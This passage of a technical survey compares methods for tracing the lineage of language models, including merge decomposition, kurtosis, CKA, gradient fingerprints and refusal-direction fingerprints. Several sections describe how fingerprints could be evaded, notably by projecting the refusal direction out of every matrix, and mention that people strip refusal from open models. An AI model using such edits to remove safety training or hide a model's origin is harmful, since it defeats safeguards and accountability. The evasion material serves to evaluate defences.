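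Those false weights add up to 1.04. In an ordinary merge the weights add up to 1 once the base is included, and requiring this removes the ambiguity. Give the base whatever weight the other candidates leave over, and $b$ cancels:

$$y - b = \sum_i \beta_i (x_i - b).$$

In the example, the equation becomes $(0.6, 0.4) = \beta_1 (1, 0) + \beta_2 (0, 1)$, so the candidates' weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the base's weight is 0. The regression now uses task vectors, and those from separate fine-tuning runs are nearly perpendicular, which makes the split easy to find. The constraint can't help if two candidates' task vectors are nearly parallel, for example because one candidate is a light fine-tune of the other. modelDNA prints a warning when their correlation exceeds 0.95.

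### Telling a merge from a sibling

The regression returns weights for any model, including one that isn't a merge. The cosine between the suspect and the fitted mixture is no help, because the shared base brings it close to 1 for almost any mixture. Bin Adil and Aamir instead measure how much better the mixture fits than the best single candidate:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{R_{\text{mixture}}}{R_{\text{best single}}},$$

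where $R$ is the part of the suspect's weights that the fit leaves unexplained. An exact merge scores close to 1, and a merge that someone fine-tuned afterwards scores around 0.4. A sibling, meaning another fine-tune of the same base, scores around 0.25 although it is not a merge at all. They therefore call a model a merge only if its gain is at least 0.30.

A sibling can reach 0.25 in a simple case. Suppose the suspect and two candidates are separate fine-tunes of one base, with perpendicular task vectors of length 1. The squared distance from the suspect is 2 to either candidate but 1.5 to their midpoint, because averaging partly cancels the candidates' individual changes. If $R$ is a squared distance, the gain is $1 - 1.5/2 = 0.25$. Three such candidates would give 0.33 and pass the 0.30 threshold. Adding the base to the list prevents this, since the base alone is at a squared distance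 of 1 and no mixture does better. The threshold's reliability therefore depends on the choice of candidates.

### Checks against published recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on three models with known histories, all from the Mistral-7B family.

| Model | Known history | Recovered weights | Gain | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B-slerp | two parents, proportions vary by layer | 0.644, 0.356 | 0.78 | merge |
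| Monarch-7B | three parents: 0.36, 0.34, 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347, 0.291 | 0.219 | ambiguous |
| AlphaMonarch-7B | descends from Monarch-7B | 1.000 on Monarch-7B | about 0 | single parent |

For NeuralPipe, the fit for each layer is more informative than the overall weights. The published recipe moves the attention matrices from one parent to the other along a zigzag curve over the 32 layers, and moves the MLP matrices along its mirror image. The recovered weights followed the attention curve with a correlation of 0.999 and the MLP curve with 0.970. The only visible error in the recovered MLP curve was at layer 0, where the parents are almost identical and no method could tell their shares apart. The overall weights were 0.644 and 0.356, although the two published curves average 0.5 per parent. Least squares gives more influence to the matrices in which the parents differ most, so the overall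 weights of a merge like this one don't show its recipe.

Monarch's estimated merge weights were within 0.011 of the published ones, but its gain was too low for the merge label. Its creator used DARE and TIES together, keeping 60% of the entries of each task vector, and the random deletions leave a residual about as large as the task vectors themselves. The task vectors of two of the three parents also have a correlation of 0.987. A threshold low enough to include Monarch, whose gain is 0.219, would also label an ordinary sibling with a gain of 0.25 as a merge. Bin Adil and Aamir suggest looking at the residual's shape instead, because the errors that DARE leaves are correlated with the parents' task vectors, while those from later fine-tuning are not.

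When the candidates for AlphaMonarch's parent were Monarch and two decoys, the fit put all the weight on Monarch. When the list contained AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not its parent, the fit spread the weight over the older ancestors and gave one grandparent 0.44. The gain was too low for a merge label, but someone who looked only at the fitted weights could easily mistake them for a merge recipe.

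The user has to find the candidate parents another way, because modelDNA's ordinary scan doesn't propose them. It flags a possible merge only when a model matches parents from different families, and most merges combine models from the same family. The regression also compares weights entry by entry, so it fails if the neurons have been reordered, and the tool rejects merges that change the number of layers.

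*Stemma*, a research prototype by the GitHub user NagaYu, takes a similar approach but allows only non-negative weights. On four test merges, it reported no false parents but found only 79% of the true ones on average, and 58% for the two TIES merges. Its tests and modelDNA's cover six merges with known recipes, too few to estimate an error rate.

A merged model's parents are easier to identify if they were trained independently. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) averaged pairs of three separately trained image models and fine-tuned the merged models. They identified both parents every time using cosine similarity alone, because the weights of independently trained models are almost perpendicular. Cosine similarity doesn't give the mixing proportions, though. One equal mix had a similarity of 0.976 with one parent and 0.192 with the other, probably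 because the first parent's weights were much larger.

### Which model came first

Quantization, pruning and adding tokens to the vocabulary leave marks that nobody can fully undo. If only one of two related models has such a mark, it is probably the later one. Stemma got the direction right for all seven pairs of this kind. It abstained on the other three, one each from supervised fine-tuning, LoRA fine-tuning and continued pretraining, which are the operations that most disputes are about.

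Even a clear mark of quantization can suggest the wrong direction of descent. If a developer releases only a quantized copy of a model and fine-tunes the private original, the public copy has the mark and the fine-tuned model doesn't, so the public copy looks like the descendant.

The overall size of the weights doesn't show which model is the parent either. In NagaYu's measurements, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B had smaller weights than its base in all eight matrices compared, while the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2-135M had larger weights in all eight.

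Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen looked for a statistic that moves steadily in one direction during training, and settled on kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For a model with weights $w$ and layer means $\mu_l$, they compute

$$k = \sum_{l} \frac{E\big[(w_l-\mu_l)^4\big]}{\big(E\big[(w_l-\mu_l)^2\big]\big)^2}.$$

The kurtosis of model weights rose during pretraining and fell during fine-tuning, while variance, skewness and entropy showed no consistent trend. The proposed explanation is that broad data pushes weights towards more varied values and narrow data needs less variety. So if two related models both come from fine-tuning, the one with the higher kurtosis is likely the parent.

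### Recovering a family tree

The MoTHer method combines kurtosis with the distance between models' weights. It first uses the distance to sort the models into families. Within a family, it scores every possible parent-to-child link by the distance, plus a penalty if the kurtosis indicates the opposite direction. A standard algorithm then finds the tree with the lowest total score in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. For LoRA models, the distance is the rank of the difference between the two models' weight matrices, since each round of LoRA adds a correction of limited rank.

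On families of image models trained for the study, MoTHer identified both the parent and the direction of descent correctly for every model when the LoRA ranks varied, and for 94% of models after full fine-tuning. It was less accurate when one tree contained both LoRA and fully fine-tuned models. The user must also specify whether each model came from general or specialized training, because the kurtosis rule reverses between the two. This is a serious weakness for language models, because continued pretraining on mathematics or code falls somewhere between general and specialized training.

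MoTHer did much worse on public models. Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three families from Hugging Face in their paper on the Model Atlas, a proposed map of all public models. It recovered 33% of the links among descendants of Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for the image model Stable Diffusion 2. A new method that used upload dates and some rules about how people publish models recovered 79%, 80% and 85%, respectively.

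Upload dates indicate the direction of descent because parents are nearly always uploaded before their children. This held for 99.73% of more than 400,000 documented relationships. Another rule is that quantized models have no children, which was true of 99.41% of them. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family fell from 80% to 37%, because a quantized copy is almost as close to the parent's children as the parent is.

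The method also distinguishes chains from fans, which look alike by weight distance. Checkpoints from one training run form a chain, where each is the parent of the next. Models trained from one parent with different settings form a fan. In a chain, models uploaded close together also have similar weights, so if distance and upload time are strongly correlated, the method takes a model's nearest predecessor as its parent. Otherwise, it picks the oldest of the model's close neighbours.

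None of these rules suits a case where someone is hiding a model's parent. The 99.73% comes from uploaders who named a parent, and those who hide one may behave differently. A developer can release a child before its parent, and an upload date does not show when a model was trained. For merges, the method uses the parents listed on the model's page when the merging tool recorded them, so its accuracy there partly depends on the documentation it is meant to replace.

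Trees based only on outputs don't establish the direction of descent either. *PhyloLM* (2024), by Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, builds a tree from the similarity of generated text and then chooses a root. In one test it recovered the right structure but put the root on the wrong model. *LLM DNA* (2025) follows a default convention and places the root at the midpoint of the tree.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, infer the direction of descent from the probabilities that models assign to training examples, without using the models' weights. If someone fine-tunes a base model on mathematics and then fine-tunes the result on translation, the final model should fit both sets of examples better than the base does, but only the translation examples better than the mathematics model does. They therefore identify a model's parent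 as the candidate that it improves on in exactly one task and does worse than in none.

For each pair they compute the average change in log-probability on every task, $\delta_\tau$, and score a candidate by

$$s = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)}, |\delta_{\min}|\big),$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the two largest changes and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest. On 25 small trees that they built themselves, the method picked the right parent for 74% of models when it used the actual training examples, and for 55.8% when it used other examples of the same tasks. Guessing would get about 17% in a seven-model tree. On the trees grown from Llama-3.1-8B, the figure without the training examples was only 23%, worse than simply calling every model a child of the root. The tester also has to know the root and all the fine-tuning tasks and have every model in the tree, and the method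 does not cover merges.

### Why merges look older than they are

Merging breaks the usual link between a model's distance from the base and its age. In the two-weight example, each fine-tune is at distance 1 from the base, but their merge is at distance 0.72. The merge is also closer to each fine-tune (0.57 and 0.85) than the base is. The shortest tree that starts at the base therefore makes the merge a child of the base and the parent of both fine-tunes, which reverses the true descent between the merge and the fine-tunes.

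*Stemma* describes the NagaYu merge, which combined 60% of a fine-tuned model with 40% of a model given continued pretraining, both from the same root. The parents were at distances of 0.000820 and 0.001610 from the root, and the merge was at 0.000678. Averaging cancelled part of what each parent had learned, so the merge was the closest to the root even though it was the youngest of the three.

NagaYu concludes that a merge's direction has to come from its decomposition, but a good linear fit alone does not show which model descends from the others. In the example, the first fine-tune equals 1.67 times the merge minus 0.67 times the second fine-tune, and these weights also add up to 1. Only the merge has all positive weights, because it lies between the other two. This is strong but not conclusive evidence of direction, because some developers subtract a task vector to remove a behaviour,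 and the resulting model also has a negative weight.

### Knowledge kept and lost along the way

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, USENIX Security, 2026) uses both models' weights and their responses. It starts from the idea that a child model keeps some of its parent's knowledge and loses or alters the rest, so the two parts together should account for the parent's knowledge.

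To represent the lost part, they build a third model, which they call the evolution model, with weights

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C,$$

where $\theta_P$ and $\theta_C$ are the weights of the claimed parent and child and $\theta_0$ are the weights from which the parent's own training started. In the Llama tests, $\theta_0$ was Llama-3.1-8B, the parents were fine-tunes of it, and the children were fine-tunes of those. For a true pair, the parent's own task vector cancels, and the evolution model is Llama-3.1-8B with the child's last round of fine-tuning subtracted.

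All three models then answer 300 prompts, five times each. The parent model converts the answers to vectors, and a small trained network condenses these to one vector per model. Another trained layer combines the vectors of the child and the evolution model. The score is the cosine between this combined vector and the parent's vector.

In families of image classifiers, scores were around 0.83 to 0.88 for true parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents, and mostly below 0.20 for unrelated models. This decline lets the method reject a claim to own a model's parent when the claimant holds only a more distant relative. On language models, it detected 97% of true relationships in the Llama family and 99% in a Qwen2.5 family, with false-positive rates of 2% and 1%. Its AUROC for telling direct parents from other models in the Llama family was 0.977.

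Shang and colleagues also offer a proof that only a true child can satisfy their equation. But the proof assumes that the weight difference between a parent and a non-descendant lacks the structure that fine-tuning produces, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The evidence therefore comes from their experiments, which used networks trained on labelled pairs of parents and children. The false-claim tests compare the true parent with other models, such as a grandparent, so they do not test whether the claimed parent or the claimed child came first.

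The subtraction also needs two models of the same shape. If the suspect has a different architecture, Shang and colleagues first distil it into a model with the parent's architecture and compare that copy. They simulated theft by fine-tuning image classifiers and then distilling them into a smaller network. The original model had 90% accuracy. The test detected 76% of students that reached 65% accuracy and 36% of those that reached 49%. A positive result here shows that the student learned from the protected model's outputs, not that it is a child.

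## Comparing activations on the same inputs

The weights of two models with different widths can't be compared entry by entry, but anyone who can run both models can give them the same prompts. Each prompt produces an activation at a chosen layer, for example at its last token, so 200 prompts give 200 points in each model's activation space. A model's internal geometry is the arrangement of these points, meaning the relative distances between them. Two models can have the same arrangement even if their activations have different numbers of coordinates.

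### Centered kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed linear CKA for comparing such arrangements. Put one model's activations in a matrix $X$, with a row for each prompt and a column for each coordinate, and the other model's in $Y$, with the prompts in the same order. Subtract the mean of each column. The matrices $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ then contain the dot products between all pairs of prompts. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it, and it equals

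$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose model A has two coordinates and places three prompts at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. Model B places them at $(0,3)$, $(-3,0)$ and $(3,-3)$, which is A's arrangement rotated 90 degrees and scaled by 3. The entry-by-entry cosine between the two sets of activations is 0, but every dot product between prompts in B is nine times the one in A, so the CKA is 1. Model C has one coordinate and places the prompts at $-2$, $1$ and $1$. It separates the first prompt from the other two, while A separates the third. The CKA between A and C is $9/(\sqrt{10}\times 6)$, or about 0.47.

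Rotating the activations doesn't change CKA because a rotation $U$ satisfies $UU^\top = I$, so $(XU)(XU)^\top = XX^\top$. Uniform scaling doesn't change it either, because it multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. A matrix that reorders the coordinates also satisfies $UU^\top = I$, so shuffling the residual stream leaves CKA unchanged, though it would defeat Thakur and Khoury's score. Reordering MLP neurons or trading scale between queries and keys doesn't change the residual stream. AWM, the weight comparison that first matches up the coordinates, uses a version of CKA on weight matrices because of these invariances.

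Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. Multiplying A's first coordinate by 10 gives a CKA of 0.80 between the stretched and original activations. Kornblith and colleagues kept this sensitivity on purpose. They proved that a score unaffected by every invertible linear change can't distinguish between models that have at least as many coordinates as there are prompts. With 200 prompts, such a score couldn't distinguish between models with 4,096 coordinates, the number in Llama-2-7b.

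### REEF

*REEF* first trained a classifier on Llama-2-7b's activations at layer 18 to tell true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on activations from Llama-2-7b's fine-tuned children, but only about 50% of the time, the level of chance, on those from unrelated models such as Mistral-7B. This showed that children keep their parent's geometry, but the classifier needed inputs with exactly 4,096 coordinates, and reordering them would have broken it. CKA can compare activations with different numbers of coordinates, and their order doesn't affect the result.

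The final method gives both models the same 200 TruthfulQA samples, takes each model's activations at layer 18 and computes the linear CKA between them. Children of Llama-2-7b averaged 0.9973 at that layer and unrelated models averaged 0.2223. Over all pairs of layers, the averages were 0.9585 and 0.2361. A high score means descent is more likely. The method has no fixed threshold, but it colour-codes the results in three bands with boundaries at 0.5 and 0.8.

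| Model compared with Llama-2-7b | How its makers changed it | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.9985 |
| CodeLlama-7b | further training on 500 billion tokens | 0.9947 |
| Llemma-7b | further training on 700 billion tokens | 0.9962 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7b, first version | structured pruning only | 0.9278 |
| Sheared-LLaMA-2.7b, final version | pruning, then further training | 0.9701 |
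| Three unrelated models (average) | independent training | 0.2223 |

These scores barely change with long training, even though it moved the weights of CodeLlama and Llemma far from Llama-2-7b's. *REEF* makes weight comparison look worse than other studies do. It reports cosines of 0.01 for both Llemma and Chinese-LLaMA-2, while Wang and colleagues measured 0.51 for Llemma and Zhang and colleagues measured 0.93 for Chinese-LLaMA-2. The enlarged vocabulary of Chinese-LLaMA-2 may explain its low score, because extra rows in the embedding matrix shift every later entry when all the weights are joined into one long vector.

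Pruning lowers CKA a little, and further training raises it again. The method still recognized Llama-2-7b after the researchers removed up to 90% of its parameters, although models pruned that heavily predicted text very poorly.

The merging results are harder to interpret. EvoLLM-JP-7b, a weight merge of three models, had a CKA of 0.9635, 0.9526 and 0.9374 with its parents. *REEF* concludes that its method can identify every parent of a merge. But the merge's weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.999 with those of each parent, as expected if all three parents are fine-tunes of the same base. Any other fine-tune of that base would probably also have a high CKA with the merge, and the comparison included none.

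FuseLLM-7b is called a merge, but it was produced by training Llama-2-7b to imitate the combined output probabilities of Llama-2-7b, OpenLLaMA and MPT-7b. FuseLLM's CKA was 0.9996 with Llama-2-7b, 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA and 0.6200 with MPT-7b. *REEF* counts all three as successful identifications, although OpenLLaMA and MPT-7b were FuseLLM's teachers, not its parents.

The two lower scores are not evidence of teaching either. CKA is the cosine of an angle, so the score of 0.9996 between FuseLLM and Llama-2-7b corresponds to 1.6°. OpenLLaMA is 47.8° from FuseLLM, so it must be between 46.2° and 49.4° from Llama-2-7b, provided the prompts and layers are the same. That puts the CKA between OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7b, an independent pair, at 0.65 to 0.69. FuseLLM therefore resembles OpenLLaMA about as much as Llama-2-7b already did. This hard negative also scores about three times as high as the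 unrelated models in the table. *REEF* describes the similarity between OpenLLaMA and Llama-2-7b as low, which is hard to reconcile with its FuseLLM scores.

The October 2024 preprint also gives FuseChat-7b, a similar model, the same three scores as Sheared-LLaMA-2.7b, to four decimal places and in the same order. This is probably a copying error, so the FuseChat results should be disregarded.

Reordering the coordinates or multiplying them all by 0.8 left CKA at 1.0000 for three models, as the algebra guarantees. Uneven stretching can lower it. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, a single-author preprint from September, Picozzi (2026) applied random invertible maps to the mid-layer activations of independent models. CKA between the models fell by 10% when the most stretched direction grew 10,000 times as much as the least stretched.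 Someone disguising a Llama-type model can't easily stretch its activations unevenly, because the normalization steps divide each activation by its overall size, which uneven stretching changes differently for every input.

*REEF* also tests whether developers can evade its method by fine-tuning a model with a penalty for resembling its parent. The fine-tuning ruined the model's general abilities, and the paper concludes that developers can't evade detection in this way, but one failed attack is weak support for such a general claim.

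Bin Adil and Aamir say that *REEF* has the strongest published robustness, but that it requires the tester to run both models on a GPU, which modelDNA does not.

### Gradient responses

Wu, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification*, probe each weight matrix with random noise. Their tool, TensorGuard, uses the same noise for every model. For a noise vector $x$ and a weight matrix $W$, it computes the output $o = xW^\top$ and then the gradient of the output's length with respect to $W$, meaning how the length would change if each weight changed slightly:

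$$G = x^\top \frac{o}{\lVert o\rVert_2}.$$

The fingerprint consists of statistics of these gradients for many matrices, including their mean, standard deviation and norm. TensorGuard measures distances between fingerprints and sorts models into families by clustering them around known base models. It reached 94% accuracy on 58 models from five families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral).

That accuracy may be weak evidence of descent. By the formula above, $G$ is the product of the noise vector and a vector of length 1, so its norm equals the length of the noise vector, whatever the weights are. If the mean is close to zero, the standard deviation depends only on that length and the number of entries in the matrix. Two of the three statistics then mostly reflect the shapes of the matrices, which independent models can share. A family label doesn't establish descent either, as Llama-2-7B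 and Llama-2-13B show.

### Independent models arrange prompts alike

Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to find similarities between independent networks, and used it to match the layers of image classifiers trained from different random initializations. Wider networks were more alike, and early layers were similar even in networks trained on different datasets. Two models can therefore have a high CKA without sharing a parent.

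Picozzi compared ten independent language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. On 200 sentence beginnings from Wikipedia, CKA at the middle layers rose from 0.35 to 0.73 as the models got larger. Part of this similarity is an artefact, since CKA still averaged 0.316 when Picozzi shuffled the prompts for one model in each pair so that the rows no longer matched. One reason is that the diagonal of each model's matrix holds each prompt's dot product with itself, which is always positive, even after shuffling. The diagonal matters more when there are few prompts and many coordinates. This fits a finding in *REEF* that the scores of unrelated models fell as the number of prompts rose from 10 to about 200.

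The choice of prompts matters even more. On 160 prompts built from eight topic templates, the independent models' middle layers had a CKA of 0.935, higher than the 0.9278 between Llama-2-7b and its freshly pruned child, Sheared-LLaMA-2.7b. The two studies used different models and layers, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a threshold can't be carried over from one set of prompts to another. In *REEF*, the gap between children and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. A tester therefore has to score independent models of similar size on the same prompts before interpreting a suspect's score.

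### Shared geometry and what is left over

Picozzi also separated what independent models have in common from what is specific to each one. This analysis uses the models' next-token probabilities instead of their activations. The distance between two prompts with next-token distributions $p$ and $q$ is the Fisher–Rao distance, which up to a constant factor is

$$d(p,q) = \arccos \sum_a \sqrt{p_a q_a}.$$

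The distance between two prompts is 0 when the model makes the same prediction after both and largest when the predictions have no tokens in common. Each model has a matrix of distances between all pairs of prompts. Picozzi replaces the distances with their ranks and averages the matrices over the models to get the shared geometry. A model's remainder is what is left of its matrix after statistically removing the shared geometry.

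To test what each part contains, Picozzi described every prompt by its distances to 40 fixed prompts and trained a probe (a simple classifier) to identify the prompt's topic from those distances. There were eight topics, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

| Geometry given to the probe | Accuracy within one model | Accuracy on a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.724 | 0.659 |
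| Remainder only | 0.407 | 0.091 |

The complete geometry transfers between independent models with little loss. The shared geometry alone gave 0.700. The remainder still carries topic information within its own model, but none of it is usable in another.

This suggests that evidence of descent should lie mainly in what remains after the shared geometry is removed. Two models that match only in the shared geometry may have learned the same things about language independently. A child starts with its parent's weights, so it should also inherit arrangements that independent models would not be expected to share. Picozzi did not test this on parents and children. A direct test would remove the shared geometry from a parent and its child, then check whether their remainders match better than those of independent models trained on similar data.

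That last comparison is needed because the remainder is not purely a sign of inheritance. In a separate analysis of the directions to which models' outputs are most sensitive, Picozzi found slightly more leftover overlap within model families (0.088) than between them (0.064). A shared training recipe may also affect this overlap, as it seems to affect the standard-deviation curves of the Qwen models.

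Activations may be a better place to look for the remainder than outputs. The ten models' rankings of distances between prompts had an average correlation of 0.88 for next-token probabilities, but only 0.62 for mid-layer activations. Independent models therefore differ more in their activations than in their predictions, which may make a parent's particular arrangement easier to recognize.

### Attribution from directions that track meaning

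Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, a preprint from May, give some evidence that a model's own geometry survives fine-tuning. They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one starting sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For a given layer, they measured how the activation at the last token moved when they replaced the starting sentence with each of the others. They then looked for directions $v$ with a large ratio

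$$\lambda(v) = \frac{v^\top S_{\text{changed}}\, v}{v^\top S_{\text{same}}\, v},$$

where $S_{\text{changed}}$ and $S_{\text{same}}$ are the average squared movements, in matrix form, for changes of meaning and for paraphrases. Activations move a lot along these directions when the meaning changes and very little when only the wording does. The projections of a model's activations onto them, joined across several layers, form its signature. To identify a suspect, the method picks the reference model with the most similar signature.

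The nine reference models came from nine families, so random guessing would be right 11% of the time. The table gives average accuracy for Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma. PCA, the standard alternative, picks the directions along which activations vary most.

| Suspect | PCA directions | Meaning directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.08% | 95.45% |
| Fine-tuned version | 83.98% | 94.20% |
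| Distilled version | 81.25% | 92.25% |

When Dasgupta and colleagues reused the original models' directions unchanged for the fine-tuned models, performance fell by only about one percentage point, so the fine-tuned models still represent meaning along their parents' directions. A test of descent needs this kind of model-specific structure.

The test is easier than a real dispute, though. Like Zhang and colleagues' test with eight candidate parents, it doesn't allow for rejecting every candidate. It includes only one model per family, so it never requires distinguishing a parent from an independent model with the same architecture. If the signatures are compared by cosine, which Dasgupta and colleagues give as an example, reordering the residual stream's coordinates would lower the similarity but not affect CKA.

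There is no reason to expect a student with fresh weights to use the same coordinates as its teacher, so 92% accuracy on the distilled versions would be surprising unless the students kept some of their teachers' weights, which would make them children too. If they kept none, signatures can pass from teacher to student through training alone, and a match would not show that the student inherited any weights.

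## Inherited directions, features and attention-head roles

CKA compares how activations are arranged across a whole layer. A tester can also check whether a single direction in activation space, attention head or learned feature occurs in the same place in the suspect model and the candidate parent. A shared location is usually better evidence of parentage than a shared ability, because independent models often learn the same abilities but store them differently.

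### The refusal direction

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, use that direction to identify a model's parent. They give the model about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and record the activation at each prompt's last token. For each layer $\ell$ they average the activations of each group, $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$ for harmful and $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$ for harmless, and scale the difference to length 1:

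$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)} \rVert_2}.$$

They then average $r_\ell$ over the middle 90% of the layers and rescale the result to length 1. This gives each model one vector with an entry for every coordinate of the residual stream. The score for two models is the cosine between their vectors.

Xu and Sheng also convert the vector into a short hash, so that an owner could publish a fingerprint without revealing the vector. Each of the hash's 512 bits records the sign of the vector's dot product with a different fixed random vector. For two vectors at an angle $\theta$, a fraction of about $1-\theta/\pi$ of the hashes' bits match. Xu and Sheng rescale this fraction so that identical vectors score 1 and perpendicular ones score about 0. A cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60°) becomes a hash score of 0.33.

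In the main test, each of 76 public derivatives of six base families was assigned to the family with the most similar hash, and all the assignments were correct. The margin in the table is the best match's lead over the runner-up. The cosines come from a separate comparison of seven base models.

| How the child was made | Cosine with parent | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.966–0.993 | 0.951 |
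| LoRA adapter | 0.795–0.961 | 0.842 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.681–0.934 | 0.823 |
| Merging | 0.669–0.785 | 0.796 |

Merges have the smallest margins, probably because they average models whose refusal directions have turned in different ways. Every merge in Xu and Sheng's results scores below 0.80, as do two fine-tuned models and one adapter, although they write that ordinary derivatives score above 0.80.

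The perfect score is also partly due to the choice of families. Gemma-2B's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates and Llama-3.1-70B's has 8,192, so the cosine similarity between their vectors is undefined. Hashing doesn't solve this, because each width needs its own set of random vectors and the resulting bits agree only by chance. The only base models that share a width are Llama-3.1-8B with Mixtral-8x7B, and Falcon-40B with Llama-3.1-70B. For most of the 76 models, a tester could have excluded nearly all the wrong families by reading the width in the configuration file.

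Xu and Sheng's comparison of refusal directions in eight independent models, most of them 4,096 coordinates wide, is more informative. They report an average absolute cosine below 0.01, though the 28 values they list average about 0.012, with a maximum of 0.031. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries would average 0.0125, so the refusal directions of independent models are no more alike than that. Llama-2 and Llama-3.1 scored 0.007, whereas spectral measures of weights can score different Llama generations as high as real parent-child pairs. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports a similar baseline, with cosines below 0.05 between refusal directions and random vectors.

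Independent models' coordinates don't correspond, so even identical refusal mechanisms would have unrelated vectors. Cosines this close to chance therefore don't show that the models refuse in different ways, but a high cosine is strong evidence of inheritance. For the same reason, reordering the residual stream's coordinates would hide a true child, as it does with Thakur and Khoury's score.

### When refusal changes

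Fine-tuning can unintentionally rotate a model's refusal direction. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that ordinary instruction tuning rotated it in all three models studied, with the largest shift early in training and strong drift in the deeper layers.

Xu and Sheng also tested two models whose makers had deliberately removed or suppressed refusal, and these scored 0.47 and 0.50. They interpret the drop as a sign of tampering with safety training and the remaining similarity as evidence of descent. However, both models are versions of Llama-3, while the only Llama parent of that size on their list is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If Xu and Sheng compared against that model, part of the drop may come from the difference between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1.

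A score near 0.5 doesn't establish tampering. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.57 against a quantized copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though nobody had edited refusal out of it. Xu and Sheng attribute the score to distillation, which they say does not preserve the original parameters. But DeepSeek trained this model from Llama-3.1-8B's weights, so, like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it is a fine-tuned descendant as well as a distilled student. Its score doesn't show that a student with randomly initialized weights would pick up its teacher's refusal direction.

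A pruned Llama model scored 0.295 against the same quantized copy. That is still above 0.2, the threshold Xu and Sheng propose for rejecting unrelated models, but they chose it after seeing the scores. The hash was worse at separating related from unrelated models. The pruned model's hash scores with its relatives were between 0.08 and 0.16, while unrelated pairs reached 0.125. One reason may be that the hash is shorter than the stated 512 bits, which would make it noisier. All the scores in both pairwise comparisons are multiples of 1/64, as a 128-bit hash would produce.

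Someone who knows the method could remove the fingerprint completely by projecting its direction out of the embedding and every other matrix that writes to the residual stream. No activation would then have a component along that direction, so the new fingerprint would be exactly perpendicular to the old one. People who remove refusal from open models already make this kind of edit with a direction taken from one layer, which may be why a fingerprint averaged over many layers partly survives it. Xu and Sheng did not test a targeted attack and list this as a limitation.

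The choice of prompts can change the score as much as tampering does. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), small random subsets of one prompt collection gave nearly the same direction as the full collection, with an average cosine of 0.96. In the same model, a direction built from a different collection had a cosine of only 0.53 with the original. Directions from refusals of harmless requests were nearly perpendicular to those from refusals of harmful ones, with a cosine of about 0.10. A tester therefore needs to run both models on the same prompts, and a published fingerprint is of little use without the prompts used to compute it.

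Xu and Sheng's method reads a model's activations and never examines its answers, although they and *TokenPrint* (2026), a later paper on output-based fingerprints, call the fingerprint behavioural. The method therefore can't be applied to a model that customers reach only through a text interface. Xu and Sheng propose that owners publish the hash with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the hash came from the private weights without revealing them. They have not built this system, and it would depend on the cooperation of whoever holds the suspect's weights. In their comparison on 48 derivatives, *HuRef* and *REEF* also identified every base model correctly, so the refusal direction offered no gain in accuracy.

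### Truth Scores for attention heads

Fine-tuned models also seem to keep the division of labour among their parent's attention heads. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Stays in the Family*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how well each head distinguishes answers that fit the given context from answers that don't. Each input consists of a passage or an image, a question, and an answer that is either correct or made up. For every head they record the output $x$ at the answer's last token and train a linear probe,

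$$p(x) = \sigma(\langle \theta, x\rangle),$$

where $\sigma$ here squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\theta$ is what the probe learns. The head's Truth Score is the probe's accuracy on examples held out of training, averaged over five splits. A model like Llama-2-7b has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it gets 1,024 scores. The similarity of two models is the correlation between their lists, head by head.

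| Comparison | Correlation of Truth Scores |
|---|---|
| Base model and its multimodal children, same dataset | 0.77–0.98 |
| Vicuna-7B and its LLaVA children, different datasets | 0.51–0.64 |
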